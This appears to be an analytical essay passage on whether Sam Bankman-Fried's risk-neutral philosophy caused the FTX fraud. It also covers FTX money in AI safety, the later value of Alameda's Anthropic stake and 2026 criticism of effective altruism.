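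MacAskill had feared that the trial would turn up a spreadsheet called something like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud", but he concluded from what he later learned that there had been no careful plan. He relied partly on *Why They Do It*, a book about white-collar crime by the Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes. Soltes finds that executives seldom weigh up a fraud before committing it. They often act without much thought, and their victims are distant enough to feel like numbers on a screen. He gives the example of the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who nearly adopted a payment scheme before a lawyer advised him against it. Other people went to prison over the same scheme. MacAskill therefore also blamed the "truly atrocious governance" at FTX, which he had heard did not have a board.

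His other argument was that the fraud had terrible expected value on any view of what is good. This is less persuasive, because the bet may have looked attractive to a man who thought he would win and didn't count his customers' losses. "Mindless" is also a poor description of the later stages, though carelessness might explain how the money first came to be in the wrong place. The appeal judges found that Bankman-Fried had falsified business records to conceal transactions while he reassured the public, which requires some thought.

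MacAskill has a stake in this question, as a founder of the movement and a former unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund. He did not completely absolve the ideas. He worried that Bankman-Fried's good works had made him feel entitled to do something wrong, an effect psychologists call moral licensing, though he didn't know how well the experiments on it replicate. He also worried about a general habit of paying too little attention to downsides. A listener on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to another of his 2024 interviews, objected that attitudes can come from ideas just as much as calculations can. That seems right, because someone who has been told for years to aim for huge successes can take big risks without calculating whether they are worthwhile.

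Greenberg, who had interviewed several people close to Bankman-Fried, suspected that Bankman-Fried had little or no capacity for guilt or for feeling other people's pain, which Greenberg calls "deficiency of affective experience". He quoted Bankman-Fried's statement that "my empathy is fake, my feelings are fake", and FTX's chief operating officer, Constance Wang, who said he had "absolutely zero empathy". MacAskill thought the theory might be true but said that autism, depression or ADHD medication could also make someone seem emotionally flat. Wang also made her comment after the collapse, when people were looking for signs they had missed.

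Greenberg did not think such a person was bound to commit fraud. He saw the deficiency as a risk factor that multiplies the effect of bad incentives, because guilt and empathy normally hold people back. He also believed that Bankman-Fried was sincere about utilitarianism. The two views are compatible, since most people who are told that stealing could maximise utility would still feel sick at the thought of doing it, while Bankman-Fried, if Greenberg is right, would have judged it by the argument alone.

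### Bankman-Fried's own account

Bankman-Fried denies that there was any fraud. Li (2026) reported his claim of innocence in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*, published four days before he lost his appeal. He said he would welcome a pardon from President Trump but had not lobbied for one. He applied for one that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

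Bankman-Fried's main argument is that FTX was solvent, by which he means it had more assets than liabilities. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, calls this definition his own. In November 2022, customers asked for their deposits back and FTX could not pay them. Some of its investments, notably its shares in the AI company Anthropic, later rose in value and helped repay customers.

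The appeal judges rejected this argument, partly because of a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*. Under that ruling, a person who uses an important lie to get someone to agree to a contract commits fraud, even if he doesn't intend to leave the victim poorer. A lucky investment therefore would not have undone the fraud. In the example above, the trader has deceived the customers even in the 40% of cases where they get all their money back.

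His defence does not settle what his motive was. He has not argued that the gamble was worth it for the sake of charity. He may never have thought of it that way, or he may have avoided saying so because it would hurt his chances of an acquittal or a pardon.

### Cause or excuse

Bankman-Fried's view of risk might have caused the fraud, meaning that he would not have taken the money otherwise. Or he might have taken the money for ordinary reasons, such as fear of losing his company, and used that view to feel better about it. Both explanations fit everything he said in interviews.

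Records from the time could show whether Bankman-Fried's view of risk led to the fraud or was an excuse for it. A memo or message from before the money was moved, weighing the good he might do against the risk to customers, would suggest a cause. If the moral argument first appeared after the shortfall, it would look more like an excuse. Ellison's testimony about lying and stealing comes close to the first kind of evidence, but she described his general outlook, not his reasons for a particular transfer.

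His spending is another clue, since someone who stole for the greater good should have spent the money on it. Some of the money went to grants and to political donations that he may have considered altruistic, but the judges also found that he spent customers' money on real estate. At the time, MacAskill accepted the explanation that the group lived in a luxury penthouse because the Bahamas had few mid-range properties. When he later listened to the 80,000 Hours interview again, he noticed that Bankman-Fried had mentioned nice apartments when Wiblin asked about luxuries. In mid-2022, Bankman-Fried told the head of his foundation that he wanted to give less than planned, though still around $100 million over the next year. Crypto prices had fallen sharply by then, so an honest donor might have done the same.

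Belief in risk-neutral giving is neither necessary for fraud nor enough to produce it. Bernard Madoff ran a vast fraud that had nothing to do with effective altruism, and many people accept risk-neutral giving without stealing. The belief could still have made the difference for Bankman-Fried, who had few scruples, no effective board and access to billions of dollars of other people's money.

On the evidence so far, Bankman-Fried's view of risk probably contributed to Alameda's losses and to his refusal to stop. The evidence that it led him to steal is weaker. It depends heavily on Ellison's account, and she described contempt for moral rules, which is separate from risk neutrality.

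### *The Altruists*

Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about the case that includes a cruder form of the doctrine, on 19 November 2026. The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026), which opens with the 80,000 Hours interview, quotes a line from the script: "Going all in every time is the mathematically optimal strategy". That is true only for someone who cares only about the average outcome, and even the real Bankman-Fried stopped at betting half his money in his 2020 thread.

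The series does not mainly blame the mathematics. *'The Altruists' Review* (Berman, 2026) describes an empire "doomed by a toxic romance" between Bankman-Fried and Ellison. The series also makes a villain of Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the rival exchange Binance and an early investor in FTX. In one scene, he threatens to destroy FTX unless the couple join him in a criminal trading scheme. *Obamas' Netflix drama 'The Altruists' turns Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud into a love story* (Roberts, 2026) points out that there is no evidence this conversation took place and that coercion never came up at the trial. Viewers complained that the series makes Ellison the mastermind of the false accounts, when the trial evidence pointed to Bankman-Fried.

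Don Wilson, who runs the trading firm DRW, called the scene with Zhao "preposterous" and said it should have highlighted "the effective altruist ethos that drove them". He was right that the threat is invented, but the trial did not establish the link to effective altruism that he stated as fact. Wang, who had watched the series with others who knew the story, wrote that it felt like "someone else's story with our names attached".

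## FTX money in AI safety and what critics made of it, 2022 to 2026

Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried to listeners in 2022 as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. People working on AI safety were among those hoping for a share, but Bankman-Fried found the cause unusually hard to budget for. For pandemics, the 80,000 Hours transcript shows, he could list projects and add up the cost: a billion or two dollars for a centre to detect new diseases early, a few billion for faster vaccines, and hundreds of millions for a bunker. The total quickly reached about $10 billion. He had no such list for AI. He thought the outcome might depend on who could buy the most computing power while the technology was advancing fastest, in which case there might be "a gigantic money pit at the end for AI safety". Otherwise, he thought AI was "more of a thinking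 thing than a money thing".

A listener asked whether Bankman-Fried would spend much of his fortune within a couple of years if AI reached a crisis, and Wiblin suggested $10 billion in three years. Bankman-Fried said yes, and wondered why the question was about years when it might be weeks or days. He was promising to turn a fortune into cash almost overnight, which FTX could not do when its customers asked for their deposits that November.

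He thought the odds of AI transforming society were extremely low within a year and moderately low within five, but that it could easily happen within 25. Since he could not rule out an early date, he was wary of any plan to spend less than a few percent of the money each year.

He also rejected the view that only direct work on AI risk matters. He argued that better politics and better newspapers might shape the political and intellectual climate in which future AI decision-makers grow up, and so affect what they do at a crucial moment. He doubted that AI would turn out to be simply safe or unsafe, but he worried about which company would build very powerful AI first, because its design choices might become permanent.

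The listener who guessed that Bankman-Fried might hold a third of the movement's money also asked how he would stop people from going out of their way to avoid antagonising him. He answered that he would not punish anyone. He said the worst he could do to a project was give it nothing, since "you can't go below zero", and people could look for money elsewhere. He planned to let others in the community give away some of his money at their own discretion, and he wanted to pay people to tell him how he might be wrong. These were sensible ways to limit the influence of Bankman-Fried's opinions, but they would not help if he ran out of money. Wiblin had asked near the start how likely Bankman-Fried was to end up giving less than $1 billion, but neither man discussed how that would affect the people he funded.

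They had come close to the subject about half an hour before the listener's question. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had cut its funding for nuclear security work, and Wiblin said that organisations and careers built on that money could start to decay. "I think that's absolutely right," Bankman-Fried said, and talked about supporting such groups until they found other funding.

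### The loss of the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's foundation hoped to give away more than $100 million in 2022, and he told Wiblin it had already started funding work on making AI more reliable. Morris counts $36.5 million that had gone to effective altruist organisations by mid-2022 in *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*. FTX also gave $5 million to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to AI safety that runs workshops on clear thinking. Peter Easton, an accounting professor, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that FTX's donations came partly or wholly from customers' money.

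The Future Fund's team resigned in November 2022, as FTX was failing, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Recipients who already had their money might have to return it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

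Grantees could therefore end up worse off than if they had never applied. For example, a research group that received $1 million, spent $600,000 of it on salaries and then had to return the whole grant would be $600,000 short.

The field's total funding recovered. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made grants worth nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk in 2025, most of them for AI safety. That is almost five times what Bankman-Fried had hoped to give to all causes in 2022. The damage was therefore heavy for particular organisations but probably temporary for the field, although a grant total doesn't measure how many people gave up on a project or a career in the meantime.

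### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's biggest payment to an organisation concerned with AI safety was Alameda's $500 million investment in Anthropic in late 2021, which bought 13.56% of the company. Anthropic was a new AI company whose co-founder Dario Amodei shared Bankman-Fried's worries about powerful AI. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026) says that Anthropic then had about 40 employees and had not yet released its chatbot, Claude.

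FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay customers. In the first sale, 24 buyers agreed to pay $884 million for 29.5 million shares, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An Abu Dhabi investment company took 16.6 million for $500 million, and Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, took 3.3 million for $100 million. After a second sale, the estate had received about $1.34 billion for 44,539,240 shares. That total came from all the buyers, although Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, writes that Jane Street spent the whole amount.

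Anthropic split its shares ten for one on 17 September 2026 (Eastmoney, *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分*, 2026), which would have turned FTX's holding into 445,392,400 shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. They were offered at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17 (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, 2026).

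| | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of FTX's holding |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda invests, late 2021 | $1.12 | $0.5 billion |
| Estate sells, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.34 billion |
| Offer price, November 2026 | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |
| First-day close, 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |

The last two rows assume that each preferred share FTX owned would have become one ordinary share. Ordinary shares come in two main classes, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as identical except for voting and conversion, so the class should make little difference to the value.

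Ignoring the split gives $4.3 billion, a tenth of the correct figure. The much higher estimates leave out dilution. When a company issues new shares to raise money, existing investors keep the same number of shares but own a smaller fraction of the company. FTX's 13.56% had already shrunk to 7.84% by 2024. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied that 7.84% by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion, with a note that the result took no account of later share issues. The same calculation at a valuation of about $960 billion gives $75 billion, another figure in circulation. By the time Anthropic went public, the shares FTX once held would have been about 2.5% to 3.4% of the company, depending on which published valuation is used.

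### Whether the gain vindicates Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried complained about the sale in an interview with *The New York Times* in November 2026, as Grigera Naón reported. Selling was reasonable, even though the shares rose about 32-fold in under three years, because the administrators owed cash to people who had never agreed to invest in an AI company. Keeping the shares would have meant gambling with those people's money a second time.

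The original investment may have been a good bet. It valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion, and the shares were worth 87 times as much at the first-day close, so even a 2% chance of that result would have made the price worth paying on average. But one success cannot show what the chance was in 2021, and an investor did not need Bankman-Fried's view of risk to make the bet. Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, bought shares in 2023, when Anthropic was valued at about $5 billion, according to EconoTimes, only a third more than at the time of the original investment.

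The gain also came too late to save FTX. The exchange was about $8 billion short in November 2022, and nobody could sell shares in a private company within a few days. Even at the 2024 price, the whole holding would have covered only a sixth of the shortfall. Collecting the $43 billion required staying solvent until November 2026, and someone who keeps betting everything is unlikely to stay solvent that long.

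Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' money for other bets around the time he invested $500 million in Anthropic. If some of the $500 million was also customers' money, the same share of the profit belonged to them.

An altruist would also want to know whether the investment made AI safer, which the share price does not show. Bankman-Fried had told Wiblin that he feared what would happen if "nonaligned AI labs" built very powerful AI first. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and has influenced them, the money may have done a lot of good. But Jacobin cites a worry, shared by many effective altruists, that research meant to make AI safe often makes it more capable too. In that case, the $500 million may have hastened the danger.

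### The critics of 2026

Anthropic's approaching IPO put effective altruism back in the news in autumn 2026, and critics often cited Bankman-Fried as evidence against the movement. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that the share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars.

Anthropic had early ties to effective altruism. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Huxiu describes both as well-known investors in effective altruist circles. By 2026 the shareholders also included large venture capital firms and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, so Torres's description no longer fits the company's ownership. It is somewhat closer on control, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote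 through a special share, though a separate trust chooses most of the board.

Torres also accuses MacAskill and others of lying about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived, when he was flying on private jets and owned $300 million of property in the Bahamas. The 80,000 Hours interview helped spread this image of modesty. Wiblin told listeners that Bankman-Fried slept on a beanbag at the office and still lived with roommates. MacAskill has said he believed the explanation he heard for the luxury penthouse. If that is true, he was gullible rather than dishonest, which is still an embarrassing failure for a movement that prides itself on checking evidence.

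Other articles attacked the movement more broadly. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) notes that President Trump had condemned it for indulging fears about AI, and argues that its real excesses are far worse. In *Effective altruism*, Carroll (2026) portrays it as an atheist religion of the tech elite that now seeks influence over AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced it because it justified hoarding wealth.

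Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, makes a more specific complaint in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026). She argues that effective altruists took credit for methods that development economists had worked out before them. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2019. She thinks tech donors then used effective altruism to excuse reckless ways of making money, and she offers Bankman-Fried as the main example. Her history is fair, but donations that use a borrowed method are no less useful. Her charge about excuses lacks evidence, as does the claim that philosophy caused the fraud.

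Scharpf sees a similar contradiction at Anthropic. By her account, over 90 pages of the company's share filing are about the danger that its AI could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI who takes those risks very seriously, had the opposite complaint about an earlier version. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says that version mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. The risk section of a share filing also covers ordinary business matters, including governance, so its length is a poor measure of how much it warns about catastrophe.

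### Funding ties and Ellison's job

Jacobin argues that effective altruism has become a way for a small, tech-centred community to fund itself. Long-term and existential risk grants made up nearly 60% of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, against about $150 million for global health and development. According to Jacobin, this spending breaks the movement's own rule of looking for important, neglected and tractable problems. It says that AI safety is not tractable because nobody has a robust technical plan, and not neglected because Anthropic is worth around $1.5 trillion.

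Neither argument is convincing as it stands. Anthropic's valuation reflects the profits investors expect from AI products, and a company can be worth a trillion dollars while few people study how its technology might go wrong. The lack of a plan might be a reason to pay people to look for one, unless more research would make no difference. Jacobin is more convincing when it describes the many conferences, think tanks and fellowships where the same community gives and receives the money. Some of those grants may be excellent, but people in the same social circle are badly placed to judge one another's work.

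Jacobin's most striking example is Caroline Ellison, who now works for Manifund, a charity that raises and distributes money for effective altruist projects. Austin Chen, who hired her, had explained the decision two months earlier in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), a post that she helped to write under her workplace pseudonym, "Carol". According to the post, she began a trial in July 2026 and became a full-time employee in August. Chen wrote that he believed in redemption, and that Ellison had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her prison sentence. He added that she had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database. Ellison apologised again for what she had done at Alameda and FTX, and said she understood why people might not want to work with her.

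Chen said he was also motivated by "a keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had given seed money to his prediction market company, Manifold, and paid for the retreat that drew him into effective altruism. He had also lost out as an FTX customer. These ties support Jacobin's point about a close-knit community better than any grant total does. Sympathetic readers objected too. Cate Hall commented that the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would probably hurt other effective altruist organisations. Another commenter asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered anyone else. A person who has served her sentence should be able to find work, but a charity that handles donors' money needs to show that it chose her for her skills.

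None of this bears directly on whether AI is dangerous, which depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. Jacobin explicitly sets aside the question of how important AI safety is. But if most of the people who assess the risk depend on donors who already believe in it, or own shares in an AI company, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers with no such ties. Anyone can check these ties in grant databases and share filings.

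### Dependence on Anthropic's wealth

The listener who worried about one man holding a third of the movement's money could now raise the same concern about Anthropic. By Cameron's figures, the company's employees hold options and other equity worth more than $270 billion at the first-day close, and Scharpf notes that the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If 1% of the employees' equity went to AI safety, that would be $2.7 billion, more than five times what Coefficient Giving spent on long-term and existential risk in 2025. Coefficient Giving also depends partly on Anthropic's fortunes, since its main funder, Moskovitz, was one of the company's first investors.

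This arrangement is less fragile than relying on Bankman-Fried in one respect, because thousands of people own the equity and can decide for themselves what to give. But their wealth rises and falls together. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17, which cut the paper value of the employees' holdings by about $40 billion. A charity that hired staff because several Anthropic donors had promised it money could lose all of those donors in the same crash.

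Donors still have a reasonable case for keeping some of the shares. Anthropic will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, and that may be when AI safety needs the most money, as Bankman-Fried thought when he promised his $10 billion. But the same donors would be funding research that might lead to calls for Anthropic to slow down, and a slowdown could cost them a large part of their fortunes.

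Existing shareholders did little to diversify through the public offering itself. Two days before trading began, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares, while existing holders planned to sell fewer than 24 million of theirs, worth about $2 billion at the final offer price.
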